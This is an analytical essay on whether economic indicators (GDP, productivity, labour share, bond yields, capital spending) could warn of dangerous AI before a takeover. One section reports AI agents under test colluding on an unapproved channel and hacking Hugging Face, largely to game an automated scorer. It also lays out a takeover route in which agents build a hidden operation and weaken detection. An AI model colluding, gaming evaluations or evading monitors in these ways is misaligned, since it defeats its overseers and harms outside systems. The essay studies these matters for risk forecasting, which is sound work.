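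We can learn little from a single quarter of growth. The U.S. economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3 percent in the third quarter of 2026 but only 0.2 percent in the last quarter of 2025, according to Brown (2026), *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*. Khaleej Times describes 4.3 percent as the fastest pace in three years, so growth in the first quarter of 2026 must have been slower, and the economy must have grown by less than 2.8 percent over the four quarters. First estimates are also unreliable. Wolfers (2026), in *The Whole GDP Conspiracy Falls Apart on One Word. Maybe Two*, counted 32 revisions at least as large as the third-quarter one in the previous 239 quarters, or about 13 percent. He also showed that the revision changed the estimated size of the economy only slightly. If the economy was worth $100 at the start of the quarter, the first estimate put it at $100.84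 at the end and the revised one put it at $101.06.

Productivity deserves more attention, since growth from using AI would have to show up there. Since late 2019, it has grown 0.7 percentage points a year faster than in the previous twelve years, leaving output per hour nearly 5 percent higher than it would have been at the old pace. But the faster growth began about three years before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, and the past year's 2.1 percent is no faster than the average since 2019.

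Carollo and colleagues, who did most of their analysis in June 2026, conclude that AI's effect on productivity has been small and that the recent pickup probably has causes that predate generative AI. Furman thinks he can see a small gain from AI "if you squint", but calls the signs debatable. Carollo and colleagues still expect AI to bring large and lasting gains eventually, because it is spreading widely, prompting other inventions and improving quickly.

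For now, AI shows up more clearly in prices, which someone watching only for faster growth would miss. Data centres have bought so many memory chips and other components that the prices of these parts have jumped. Carollo and colleagues judge that this increase, together with more expensive software, was large enough to raise overall inflation.

### The Stanford tracker

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Transformation Tracker* is a more systematic way to decide when a figure is unusual. The lab uses it to follow twelve indicators, mostly from US data, and look for signs of a change at least as large as the Industrial Revolution but much faster. The lab chose direct measures of economic impact over more speculative ones that might move earlier, so the tracker is meant to confirm a transformation rather than predict one.

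The lab tests each indicator in several steps:

1. Researchers fit a straight-line trend to the indicator's history up to 2019, usually from 1997. They also estimate how long it tends to stay above or below the trend.
2. They use this to simulate many possible paths for the years after 2019. The simulated paths centre on the trend's level in 2010, as if the trend had stopped there.
3. They compare the average of the latest year of real data with the same average in the simulations.
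4. A reading in the top 5 percent of simulations counts as strong evidence of transformation. One between the 80th and 95th percentiles is mild evidence, and one in the bottom 20 percent is contradictory evidence. Everything else is neutral.

On 1 July 2026, the tracker had six neutral indicators, four mild, two strong and none contradictory. The lab said it saw "no decisive evidence of transformation".

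| Result | Indicators |
|---|---|
| Neutral | Output growth; TFP growth; labour productivity growth; growth in energy use; capital's share of electronics; the highest capital share in any industry |
| Mild | Ten-year real interest rate; information-processing equipment as a share of all equipment; software as a share of software and research; growth in electricity generation |
| Strong | Capital share of income; software and research as a share of business assets |

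The two industry measures add up the share of a product's price that goes to owners of capital at every stage of the supply chain. If a household pays $1,000 for a computer, part goes to the maker's workers and shareholders, and the rest goes to suppliers, who divide it among their own workers, owners and suppliers. If capital's share reached 100 percent, machines would be making machines with no human work anywhere in the chain, which is the condition for the most extreme growth models. Both measures are flat, though the one for electronics may be falling slightly.

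If nothing had changed since 2010, chance alone would produce an average of 0.6 strong readings and 1.8 mild ones among twelve indicators. The tracker has more of both. But both indicators with strong readings had been rising for years, and the lab's own notes describe each as continuing that trend. Holding the trend flat from 2010 makes strong readings likely for indicators that were already rising. For example, a share that had risen by 0.2 points every year since 1997 would now be 3.2 points above its 2010 level. If it normally varied by about a point, that would easily count as a strong reading, even though the trend had never changed.

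The lab chose this on purpose, because it counts a continuing trend as evidence too. That is reasonable for studying whether information technology is slowly remaking the economy. But an observer worried about dangerous AI needs to know whether something new has begun, and this choice makes a strong reading a poor sign of that.

The lab left out three of Nordhaus's signs. One is how easily capital can replace labour, which nobody measures consistently. Another is productivity that the standard accounts miss, which the lab hopes to add later. It dropped the third, the ratio of capital to output, because the expected direction of change is unclear. Firms might buy many computers before output rises, which would raise the ratio, and later produce far more from each machine, which would lower it.

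### The labour share and jobs

The labour share, at 53.0 percent, is the lowest since the series began in 1947. Full automation would push the share down towards zero, but this record low is weak evidence of AI's effect, because the share has been falling for decades and was setting record lows before chatbots could have contributed. It also reflects the same change as the rising capital share in Stanford's tracker, so the two are not separate evidence.

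The labour share can also fall for reasons that have nothing to do with automation. It equals labour cost per unit of output divided by the price of that output:

labour share = (hourly pay ÷ output per hour) ÷ price

Hourly pay rose at an annual rate of 2.9 percent in the third quarter and productivity at 3.6 percent, so labour cost per unit of output fell at a rate of 0.7 percent. Over the full year, labour cost per unit rose by 2.4 percent, so the labour share fell if firms' prices rose by more than that. The labour share can fall without any job being automated, for example when an oil company's prices jump while its wage bill stays the same. Profits could have risen in 2026 for several reasons, including high energy prices and AI driving up the price of memory chips.

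An observer could instead check whether the labour share is falling faster than its old trend, but this takes time. If AI doubled a decline of 0.2 percentage points a year, the labour share would be only one point lower after five years than it would otherwise have been, and normal swings could easily hide a difference that small.

Job data show little sign of mass automation so far. Employers had 7.5 million openings in September 2026, and 3.4 million people quit their jobs, more than in August. Layoffs were steady at 1.6 million, and new claims for unemployment benefits later fell to a 57-year low. Output rose quickly while hours worked barely grew. AI doing more of the work could explain this, but so could an ordinary quarter in which firms got more from the staff they had.

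Carollo and colleagues find that AI's effects on employment are small and somewhat mixed. They see some effect on people early in their careers and in a few narrow occupations, and they think most of the change is still ahead. This pattern could easily be missing from headline figures, because a firm that uses AI to avoid hiring two graduates causes no layoffs or unemployment claims.

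## How much warning growth figures could give

US output, productivity and employment all looked fairly ordinary in late 2026. If AI started to speed up growth, the amount of warning would depend on how fast AI output was rising, how long statisticians took to confirm the change, and how large AI had to become before it was dangerous. Forecasters have some evidence about the speed and the delay, but nobody knows the dangerous size, so a useful calculation has to cover several possible sizes.

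### The notice before any delay

Christiano's additive model, which simply adds AI output to everything else the economy produces, is enough for a first estimate. Suppose AI output multiplies by *g* every year and currently equals *r* percent of the rest of the economy. Over the next year it rises from *r* to *gr* percent, so it adds about (*g* − 1) × *r* percentage points to growth. AI therefore begins to add one point when

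*r* = 1 / (*g* − 1) percent.

If AI output triples every year, this happens when it equals 0.5 percent of the rest of the economy. A year later it equals 1.5 percent, and an economy that would have grown 3 percent has grown 4 percent. If AI becomes dangerous once its output reaches *d* percent of the rest of the economy, then

notice in years = ln(*d* / *r*) / ln *g*.

| Yearly growth in AI output | AI output when it begins to add a point | Notice if danger begins at 100 percent | At 10 percent | At 3 percent | At 1 percent |
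|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| twofold | 1 percent | 6.6 years | 3.3 years | 1.6 years | none |
| threefold | 0.5 percent | 4.8 years | 2.7 years | 1.6 years | 0.6 years |
| tenfold | 0.11 percent | 3.0 years | 2.0 years | 1.4 years | 1.0 year |

Fast growth in AI output shortens the warning if AI becomes dangerous only once its output is large, because AI reaches that level sooner. If AI becomes dangerous while its output is still small, fast growth gives more warning, because it raises GDP growth earlier in AI's expansion. Output that doubles each year has to reach 1 percent of the rest of the economy before it adds a percentage point to growth, while output that grows tenfold a year adds a point when it is much smaller.

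The calculation makes these assumptions:

- AI neither raises nor lowers what people produce. If people and AI work better together, growth rises earlier and the notice is longer. If displaced workers can't find other useful work, it is shorter.
- AI output grows at a steady rate.
- The rest of the economy stays the same size. If it grows 3 percent a year, the longest notice rises from 6.6 to 6.9 years.
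- Statisticians count all AI output, in the year AI produces it.
- AI becomes dangerous when its output reaches a fixed size.

The last assumption is the weakest. AI is dangerous because of what it can do and what it has access to, and two systems with the same sales could differ greatly in both. In his reply to *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast*, Christiano allowed for AI revenue of anywhere from tens of billions to tens of trillions of dollars before transformative AI. In today's economy, $10 trillion is about 8 percent of world output and $100 billion is less than 0.1 percent. On these assumptions, people would have two or three years' notice if transformative AI arrived when revenue reached $10 trillion, and none if it arrived at $100 billion.

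There is better evidence for the growth rate. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that AI companies' revenue has grown about threefold a year and the world's stock of AI chips about 3.3-fold. Anthropic's and OpenAI's combined revenue, now about 0.11 percent of world GDP, grew more than fourfold in under a year. If that revenue is a fair proxy for AI output and triples every year, AI will begin to add a percentage point to annual world GDP growth in about 1.4 years. The tenfold case is well above any growth rate seen in industry-wide sales.

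### Publication, revisions and noise

The table overstates the warning time because it counts from the start of the year in which AI adds the extra point of growth. Nobody can see that point until the year has ended and statisticians have measured it.

BEA normally publishes a first estimate of US growth about a month after a quarter ends, and two more estimates over the following two months. The first estimate for the third quarter of 2025 was due on 30 October, but a government shutdown delayed it until 23 December, according to BEA's *Gross Domestic Product, 3rd Quarter 2025 (Initial Estimate) and Corporate Profits (Preliminary)* (2025). The estimates also move a good deal. The release history in BEA's *GDP Price Index* (2026), together with later figures from Brown and The Rio Times, gives these annual rates:

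| Quarter | First estimate | Second estimate | Third estimate | Latest figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fourth of 2025 | 1.4 percent | 0.7 percent | 0.5 percent | 0.2 percent |
| First of 2026 | 2.0 percent | 1.6 percent | 2.1 percent | 2.5 percent |
| Second of 2026 | 1.5 percent | 1.5 percent | 2.2 percent | 2.2 percent |
| Third of 2026 | 3.4 percent | 4.3 percent | due 23 December | 4.3 percent |

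Every quarter's figure has moved by at least half a point since its first estimate, and one by more than a full point, so a revision could easily hide an extra point of growth from AI or be mistaken for one. In December 2025 the official figure for the first quarter of that year was a fall of 0.6 percent, according to Fox Business' *US economy grew much faster than expected in the third quarter*, but by November 2026 it had been revised to a rise of 0.1 percent. These revisions partly cancel over a year. The four first estimates average 2.1 percent and the latest figures average 2.3 percent, so the first estimates were nearly right for the year as a whole.

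The larger problem is that growth itself varies. Since the start of 2025, US quarterly growth has ranged from 0.1 to 4.3 percent, with a standard deviation (roughly the typical distance from the average) of about 1.8 points. If the swings are independent, averaging four quarters halves the standard deviation to 0.9 points. A reasonable test might be whether a year's growth is at least two standard deviations, or 1.8 points, above normal. If normal growth is 2.5 percent, the economy would have to grow 4.3 percent over the year, matching the pace of the third quarter of 2026 for four quarters.

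AI's contribution to the past year's growth reaches 1.8 points when AI output is 3.6 percent of the rest of the economy in the twofold case, 2.7 percent in the threefold case and 2.0 percent in the tenfold case. This happens 1.8, 1.5 and 1.3 years after AI begins to add a point. Another month passes before BEA's first estimate. Subtracting these delays leaves:

| Yearly growth in AI output | Total delay | Notice left if danger begins at 100 percent | At 10 percent | At 3 percent | At 1 percent |
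|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| twofold | 1.9 years | 4.7 years | 1.4 years | 0.3 years late | 1.9 years late |
| threefold | 1.6 years | 3.2 years | 1.1 years | about none | 1.0 year late |
| tenfold | 1.3 years | 1.6 years | 0.6 years | 0.1 years | 0.4 years late |

Whatever the speed, growth figures give a warning only if AI becomes dangerous after its output passes roughly 2 to 4 percent of the rest of the economy. Any positive warning time in the table also includes the time governments need to agree on what the figures mean and act on them.

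The test is also lenient. The 2021 rebound from the pandemic would have passed it without AI, and a boom in data-centre construction might pass it too. Finding the cause would take more data and more time. A slower contribution from AI might never stand out. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine in ten of whom reported that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise their firms' output by 0.8 percent over the next three. That is less than 0.3 percentage points a year, which would take about 45 years of quarterly figures to detect at the present level of noise.

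Observers can recover some of the lost time by watching US growth instead of world growth. The US produces about a quarter of world output and is home to the largest AI companies. If all AI output counted towards US GDP, US growth would show the extra percentage point when AI was only a quarter as large relative to the world. This would bring the signal forward by 2.0 years in the twofold case, 1.3 years in the threefold case and 0.6 years in the tenfold case. The real gain would be smaller, because much of AI's benefit goes to customers abroad.

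Forecasters also publish nowcasts, which estimate the current quarter's growth from monthly data. *Upward Revision in GDP, “Core GDP”* (Chinn, 2026) reports that nowcasts on 25 November 2026 pointed to 2.9 percent growth for the fourth quarter. BEA also estimates gross domestic income, which adds up what people and firms earn and should equal GDP. It rose at a rate of 4.4 percent in the third quarter, close to the GDP figure. Nowcasts save some weeks and the income measure catches some errors, but neither removes the economy's real ups and downs, which cause most of the delay.

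### What shortens the notice further

The calculation assumes that AI output reaches customers as soon as it exists. In practice, a developer uses a new system before selling it, and each month of private use shortens the warning by a month. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, reproduced an OpenAI chart of its researchers' AI use. The median researcher's daily use rose from about $150 worth in early July 2026 to about $600 worth by late August. He guessed that the jump began when staff got access to the model that OpenAI later released as GPT-6 Astra. If so, OpenAI's researchers had Astra for about five weeks before its release on 3 September. Five weeks makes little difference to a warning of 1.1 years, but a developer that kept its best system to itself for a year would eliminate nearly all of that warning.

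A developer can also use its AI's work for research and never sell it. National accounts value such research mostly at cost. In the extreme case where they leave it out entirely, putting half of all AI output into research would delay the growth signal by the time AI output takes to double, which is a year in the twofold case and about seven months in the threefold case. If 90 percent went into research, the delay in the threefold case would be 2.1 years. An AI that became dangerous when AI output reached 10 percent of the rest of the economy would then do so a year before the signal appeared.

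Cunningham and colleagues quote a statement from OpenAI that the share of its research computing used for internal coding by AI grew 100-fold in six months. The statement doesn't give the share itself. Because a share can't exceed 100 percent, it must have started at 1 percent or less, and even after the increase it could still be a modest amount of computing.

AI output might speed up after it begins to affect GDP growth. Suppose it has been tripling every year, then starts growing tenfold a year just as it begins to add a percentage point to GDP growth. The time until it reaches 10 percent of the size of the rest of the economy falls from 2.7 years to 1.3, which leaves about seven months of warning after the delays. The amount of warning therefore depends heavily on whether AI can speed up its own development, which economists and forecasters have tried to model.

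### Ability and impact in Davidson's 2023 report

In his second major report for Open Philanthropy, Davidson examined how long takeoff would last. He considered measuring it as the time annual GDP growth would take to rise from 5 percent to 30 percent, which would be easy to observe. He decided against this because AI's abilities might grow explosively while bottlenecks reduced or delayed the effect on GDP.

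He instead measured the time between AI that could readily automate 20 percent of the cognitive tasks in the economy, weighted by their 2020 value, and AI that could automate all of them. "Readily" meant that firms could profitably reorganise their work around the AI within a year if they made it a priority. About half of a world GDP of $100 trillion pays for labour, so AI at the 20 percent mark could add about $10 trillion a year if everyone used it. He thought AI at the 100 percent mark could very likely disempower humanity permanently if that were its goal.

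The estimate rests on effective compute, which is the quality of the algorithms multiplied by the amount of computing a dollar buys and the dollars spent on the largest training run. Davidson guessed that AI able to do all the tasks would need about 10,000 times as much effective compute as AI able to do a fifth of them. Human investment alone might raise effective compute about tenfold every two years, so closing the gap would take eight years. He then let AI automate part of the research, which speeds up the later stages. With his best guesses as inputs, his full model gave five years. When he varied all the inputs at random, the median was about three years, and the middle 80 percent of results ran from 0.8 to 12.5 years.

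Davidson called this a capabilities takeoff and distinguished it from an impact takeoff, the growth in what AI does in the economy. If AI systems shared human goals, he expected the impact takeoff to take longer. Going from using AI in 20 percent of tasks to more than 95 percent might take ten years, because firms adapt slowly, workers resist and cautious people keep the final decisions. If the systems did not share human goals, he expected the impact takeoff to be faster than the capabilities takeoff, because people would limit AI's influence until the systems could disempower them and push past those limits.

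On this account, GDP could follow the slow schedule for most of takeoff and give little sign of AI's new abilities. In a summary of the report, Davidson gave about a 15 percent chance that AI would add less than $3 trillion a year to the economy before some system could disempower humanity. He did not go higher because he expected such a system to be able to do more than 60 percent of cognitive tasks, while $3 trillion corresponds to automating only about 6 percent, and because developers would be trying hard to make money from AI and to keep it from taking over.

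His $3 trillion was about 3 percent of world output at the time, close to the point where AI's contribution would stand out from the noise. His figures therefore implied about an 85 percent chance that AI would be large enough to show up before it could take over. That would not guarantee much time to respond, and he called the remaining 15 percent the least robust probability in the summary.

Davidson's report is now more of a historical document. Its model treats data as unlimited, ignores delays between building and using AI, and includes no way to predict deception. It also assumed that AGI would be very hard to train. When Davidson assumed a much lower training requirement, his estimated chance of a takeoff shorter than a year rose from about 25 to about 40 percent.

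### Whether AI is speeding up its own development

Cunningham and colleagues had more recent data. They asked when AI progress would become self-sustaining, meaning that it would keep accelerating even if the number of researchers and the amount of computing stopped growing. Better AI helps researchers find better algorithms, and better algorithms produce better AI. The loop sustains an acceleration if

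return to research × effect of AI's ability on research effort × effect of better algorithms on AI's ability > 1.

They measure ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. They set the return to research at 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. Judging by past models, raising the index by one point takes about 15 percent more effective compute, so each one-point gain must make research about 15 percent more productive to keep the loop going.

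Cunningham and colleagues estimate that engineers' actual productivity gain has been about 9 percent per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when AI did little to speed up engineers. Anthropic's staff later reported that AI made them four times as productive, which is about what 16 successive gains of 9 percent would produce. The researchers think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, since it comes from the engineers' own impressions.

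On that estimate, the effect of AI's ability on research would have to be about 1.7 times as strong to sustain an acceleration. In a METR survey they also cite, technical workers reported gains of only 1.4 to 2 times. Spread over the same 16 points, those gains come to 2 to 4 percent a point, so the effect would have to be about 3.5 to 7 times as strong. Naam's estimate of five to ten times for the whole loop overlaps with the upper end of this range. But an average over the whole period hides any recent improvement, and Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point is rising. Two of the researchers wrote in a note for METR (2026) that the calibration is "very loose" and that they can't rule out an extended and rapid acceleration.

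In one case their model covers, AI might improve quickly at narrow abilities, such as finding better algorithms, without improving much at the broad range of work that makes up the economy. AI progress could accelerate if only the narrow abilities fed back into research, and growth figures would not show it because output would not accelerate too. They consider such an acceleration more likely in the near term than a broad one, and expect it mostly in tasks with easily checked results, such as software, games and mathematics. Breaking into computers is probably another such task, because an attempt either works or fails.

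A developer can also use extra revenue or investment to buy more chips, build better models with them, and earn money to buy still more. Cunningham and colleagues note that this already happens inside AI companies and might speed up progress even if the effect on the wider economy stayed small.

Scarce chips, diminishing returns or algorithms that help only in larger training runs could slow the loop. So could local opposition to data centres, which led to the cancellation of at least 20 US projects in the first three months of 2026. In 2025, experts saw a 20 percent chance that effective compute would be growing three times as fast by 2029, while forecasters with strong track records saw an 8 percent chance. If these obstacles keep the loop weak, the steady growth rates in the notice calculation are a fair guide. But if the loop strengthens enough, AI progress could accelerate too quickly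 for quarterly statistics to track.

### What happened in 2026

The events of 2026 are a small test of whether dangerous abilities or economic effects appear first. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that the hack lasted several days and that the agents coordinated it on an unapproved message board. Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research spent a total of six days at OpenAI investigating it.

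Ajeya Cotra, who had earlier defined transformative AI in terms of growth, was one of the investigators. In her account, *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (Cotra, 2026), about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. Most were trying to learn how an automated scorer would judge them so that they could cheat more effectively.

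OpenAI found that its unreleased Astra model had become unusually good at hacking. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) places the model at the Critical level for cybersecurity under the Preparedness Framework, the company's own rules for rating dangerous abilities. Earlier models had reached only the High level. With the right tools and access, a model at the Critical level can find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Tarre's *OpenAI says Astra may hit critical cyber threshold* (2026) reports that Astra was not involved in the Hugging Face attack, and OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) also treats the two developments as separate.

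At each of these dates, anyone watching growth would have seen an ordinary figure:

| 2026 | Event | Latest official US growth figure |
|---|---|---|
| 7–13 July | Activity that METR investigated, including the attack | 2.1 percent, for the first quarter |
| 26 August | METR publishes its report | 1.5 percent, for the second quarter |
| 1 September | OpenAI rates Astra Critical | 1.5 percent, for the second quarter |
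| 3 September | OpenAI releases Astra | 1.5 percent, for the second quarter |

BEA released an estimate of second-quarter growth the day METR's report came out. The first figure for the quarter in which both developments took place appeared on 29 October, eight weeks after the Critical rating. Even after its upward revision, growth over the past year is only about 2.3 percent. Carollo and colleagues had found only a small effect of AI on productivity by the middle of the year.

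At least one dangerous ability appeared before AI clearly showed up in aggregate economic statistics. If we take the revenue of Anthropic and OpenAI as a proxy, AI output was then about 0.1 percent of world GDP. From that level, AI output would begin to add a percentage point to annual world growth after about three years if it doubled every year, or after about 1.4 years if it tripled every year. Growth figures would not have given warning of this particular ability until years after it appeared.

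That falls well short of showing that a takeover would come first. Nothing decisive followed either development. OpenAI kept control of Astra and released it widely two days after rating it Critical, with stronger protections against harmful hacking, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026). Hacking is only one of the abilities a takeover might need, and the rating is OpenAI's judgement of its own product.

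These events are compatible with Christiano's view, since he expected AI's abilities to improve gradually, which leaves room for lesser failures before a disaster. They count against the stronger idea that AI can do serious harm only after it has spread through the economy. They also count a little against Yudkowsky's picture of a world that looks normal until the end, because people outside OpenAI did get a warning. That warning came from an investigation, and the full reports took about six weeks to appear. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026), published the same day as the reports, listed what OpenAI had still not disclosed.

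Cotra takes the incident more seriously than one would expect from the growth figures. She wrote that, compared with the cheating developers had reported six months earlier, it felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". She described a route to takeover in which agents set up a hidden operation inside an AI company, weaken the systems meant to detect it, and draw in newer models as the company hands them more of its work. By the end, governments and armies might depend on the same AI systems.

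One reader of her post thought the agents might simply have been trying very hard to complete their task. Another asked why OpenAI had not run its tests on machines with no outside connection. Cotra noted that the agents had not tried very hard to hide or to plan far ahead. Her probability is a personal judgement rather than the result of a model.

Her route would leave few traces in GDP until near the end, because only the last stage requires wide use of AI outside the company. The point of no return could come well before that. In late August she thought leading agents would probably be able to set up such a hidden operation within six months. In that time, BEA would publish first estimates for about two more quarters.

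## Indicators proposed as earlier warnings

If growth figures would come too late to expose the kind of hidden operation Cotra described, people need something else to watch. Forecasters have suggested bond yields, data-centre budgets, tests of hacking skill and several measures taken inside AI companies. A good warning sign would meet four criteria:

- It moves well before the point of no return. Moving before GDP isn't enough.
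- It rarely gives a false alarm, because people learn to ignore an indicator that rises in every technology boom.
- Companies can't easily game it, and it doesn't run out of range as AI improves.
- Outsiders can see it without relying on the company they are worried about.

Nobody can check the first criterion against experience because, as far as anyone knows, AI has not yet caused a point of no return. An observer can only reason from the usual order of events, in which a company builds data centres, trains a model in them, uses the model privately and then sells it, and customers eventually produce more with it. The early steps happen inside companies, where outsiders see least, so an indicator that does well on the first criterion often does badly on the last.

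### Revenue and capital spending

AI companies' revenue can multiply many times while AI is still too small to affect world growth, which is why Christiano chose it for his test. But a system earns nothing until its developer sells it. In spring 2026 Anthropic withheld its model Claude Mythos Preview from the public because it could find critical security flaws in widely used operating systems and browsers. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* reports that the company at first gave access to just over 40 organisations, so that defenders had a head start. Anthropic's sales were rising fast at the time, but an observer could have learned almost nothing from them about its most dangerous model. Revenue also rises when companies sell harmless products, so it gives many false alarms.

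Capital spending comes earlier, because a company needs a data centre before it can train a model there. Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, added up the capital spending of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle from company filings and forecasts:

| Year | Capital spending | Size relative to US GDP |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $155 billion | 0.6 percent |
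| 2024 | $226 billion | 0.8 percent |
| 2025 | $381 billion | 1.2 percent |
| 2026 (forecast) | $755 billion | 2.4 percent |
| 2027 (estimate) | $1,090 billion | 3.4 percent |

These totals include some spending on warehouses and offices, and the companies spend part of the money outside the US. The totals also leave out private firms such as xAI and smaller data-centre owners, which added about $38 billion in 2025.

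Wachter and Wachter used AI companies' spending to infer how much productivity growth the companies must expect. A company that borrows and builds on this scale risks bankruptcy unless its profits grow to match. Assuming the companies expect at least to break even, the researchers calculated that the AI sector would have to become about 2.7 times as productive to justify the spending estimated for 2027. That alone would add about 5 percentage points to US GDP by 2030. When the researchers allowed for further jumps of the same size, each with a 50 percent chance a year for two years, the extra growth by 2030 ranged up to 58 percentage points.

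The calculation assumes that the companies are right. Investment in telecommunications peaked at about 1.5 percent of GDP in the late 1990s, and that boom ended in a crash. *Speculative Growth and the AI "Bubble"* (Caballero, 2026) describes how temporary optimism can raise share prices, investment and real interest rates together. The new equipment makes high investment worthwhile if the optimism lasts long enough, but the economy returns to where it started if the optimism ends too soon. During the boom, an observer couldn't easily tell which outcome to expect. Capital spending is an indicator that is hard to fake and has no upper limit, but it only tracks how much computing power companies are buying, and they could use the same machines to train a safe model or a dangerous one.

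Share prices are harder still to interpret. According to *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023), faster growth would raise companies' future profits, but it would also raise interest rates, which makes those profits worth less today, and fear of extinction would lower prices. AI progress can also make particular companies less valuable. Axios reports that public software companies lost $2 trillion in value in ten weeks in early 2026, as investors realised how much of the companies' work AI could do.

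### Real interest rates

A real interest rate is what a lender earns after inflation. Governments sell bonds that compensate their holders for inflation, so anyone can look up the real rate that investors accept for lending over 10, 20 or 30 years. Chow and colleagues argue that these rates should rise if investors expect transformative AI, whether they expect it to go well or badly. The argument has four steps:

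1. People save in order to spend later, so how much they save depends on how useful they think money will be later.
2. If they expect AI to make them far richer, an extra dollar in the future will matter less to them than a dollar today, so they save less and borrow more.
3. If they expect AI to kill everyone, a dollar in the future is worth nothing to them, so again they save less and borrow more.
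4. In both cases fewer people want to lend and more want to borrow, so borrowers have to offer a higher real rate.

In its simplest form, the theory is an equation:

*r* = *ρ* + *σg*

Here *r* is the real interest rate, *g* is expected growth, and *σ* measures how strongly people prefer steady spending over time to spending that rises or falls. *ρ* is the rate at which people discount the future, which accounts for the chance that they won't be alive. If *ρ* is 1 percent and *σ* is 1, the real interest rate is 3 percent when expected growth is 2 percent, and 31 percent when expected growth is 30 percent.

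In an earlier online post, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish gave the example of someone who thinks there is a 50 percent chance that humanity will be extinct next year. If this person borrows $10 today at zero interest, they expect to repay only $5 on average. Borrowing stops being a bargain for them only when the interest rate reaches 100 percent.

Unlike GDP, real interest rates can respond to an expected takeover even if growth never rises, so in principle they could give a warning in the world Yudkowsky describes. They can also move long before growth does. If investors were certain that growth would stay at 2 percent for 25 years and then run at 30 percent, the simple equation would put today's 30-year real rate between 7 and 8 percent.

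Investors are not certain, so the online post also contains a model with probabilities. In each year there is some chance that transformative AI arrives. It then has a 15 percent chance of causing extinction and an 85 percent chance of raising growth to 30 percent. Compared with a world in which nobody expects transformative AI, the model raises the 30-year real rate by these amounts:

| Chance of transformative AI | Rise in the 30-year real rate |
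|---|---|
| 10 percent by 2043 | 0.5 points |
| 20 percent by 2043 | 1.1 points |
| 45 percent by 2043 | 3 points |
| 50 percent within ten years | 6.5 points |
| 50 percent within five years | 13.0 points |

Changing the assumed chance of extinction from 0 to 100 percent increases the predicted real interest rate only from 5.8 to 6.3 percent, because expecting great wealth and expecting extinction both raise rates. The 30-year real rate in the US was 1.6 percent at the end of 2022, and real rates in the researchers' data had never passed 5 percent. They concluded that either transformative AI was probably decades away or markets were badly wrong. By July 2026 the Stanford Digital Economy Lab was counting the 10-year real rate as mild evidence of transformation.

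An investor who expects an AI takeover can bet on rising interest rates by selling long-term government bonds, but the bet pays only if other investors come to agree before the takeover happens. Chow and colleagues accept this but argue that markets would stay wrong to the end only if takeoff were very abrupt and investors were also unusually slow to use available information. They cite cases in which investors worked things out early. For example, lithium producers' shares rose 461 percent after American hydrogen bomb tests in 1954, although the government had not revealed that the bombs used lithium.

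That case offers limited reassurance, because somebody knew what was in the bomb. If an AI system is deceiving its developers, there may be no insider whose knowledge could reach the market. Markets might also fail to give warning in Kokotajlo's quieter scenarios, because investors who expect to be repaid might keep lending at ordinary rates for years after the point of no return.

Real rates also move for reasons unrelated to AI. The US 30-year rate rose by about two points during 2022, which Chow and colleagues attribute mostly to inflation, the war in Ukraine and tighter monetary policy. In their framework, a belief in a 2 percent annual chance of human extinction would raise the rate by about as much. Christensen and Rudebusch (2026) describe disagreement inside the Federal Reserve about the natural rate, the real rate that would prevail if the economy were neither overheating nor in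 a slump. Policymakers there have debated how AI affects it, and Stephen Miran, a governor, argued that recent fiscal policy, including tariffs, was pushing it down strongly.

People save more when they are unsure about the future, which lowers interest rates. In Wachter and Wachter's model, AI brings expected growth of about 7 percent a year in the long run, but with large risks, and the interest rate on safe bonds rises only about half a percentage point. Under the simple equation linking interest rates to expected growth, an increase in expected growth from 2 to 7 percent would raise the rate by five percentage points. If Wachter and Wachter are right, investors could expect very fast growth while bond yields barely moved.

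Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) raises another difficulty, that economic growth can take different forms. People who expect only to afford more of what they already buy have little reason to save, but those who expect AI to produce a treatment for ageing might save more than before to pay for it.

The evidence on how people respond to the prospect of death is indirect. Chow and colleagues cite research from Malawi, where people saved more and spent more on education after a new AIDS treatment lengthened their lives. People who learn early that they carry the gene for Huntington's disease, which shortens life, are 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. These findings support the third step for individuals, but each concerns a personal danger that people understood and believed was real.

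Even a clear rise in interest rates would be ambiguous. In *Pricing Transformative AI* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025), "doom" and "bliss" have the same effect on bond prices, because money stops mattering after either. An observer who saw rates jump could tell that investors expected a drastic change, but not whether they expected a good or bad one.

Bond yields have so far moved in the opposite direction from what the simple theory predicts. The July 2026 version of the same paper, *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, examines US government bond yields around 30 major model releases between November 2022 and December 2025. Long-term yields fell, by more than a tenth of a percentage point for some bonds, and stayed lower for about six weeks. A comparison with thousands of sets of randomly chosen dates found that the falls were larger than chance would easily produce. They were statistically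 significant only for the 17 releases after which the median forecast date for general AI on Metaculus, a forecasting website, moved earlier.

Under the simple theory, impressive models seem to have made investors expect slower growth or a smaller chance of doom or bliss. The researchers estimate that, if only the annual probability of doom or bliss changed, the average release lowered it by 0.098 percentage points. Thirty such releases would lower it by nearly three points, so investors in late 2022 would have to have thought it was at least 3 percent, which seems unlikely.

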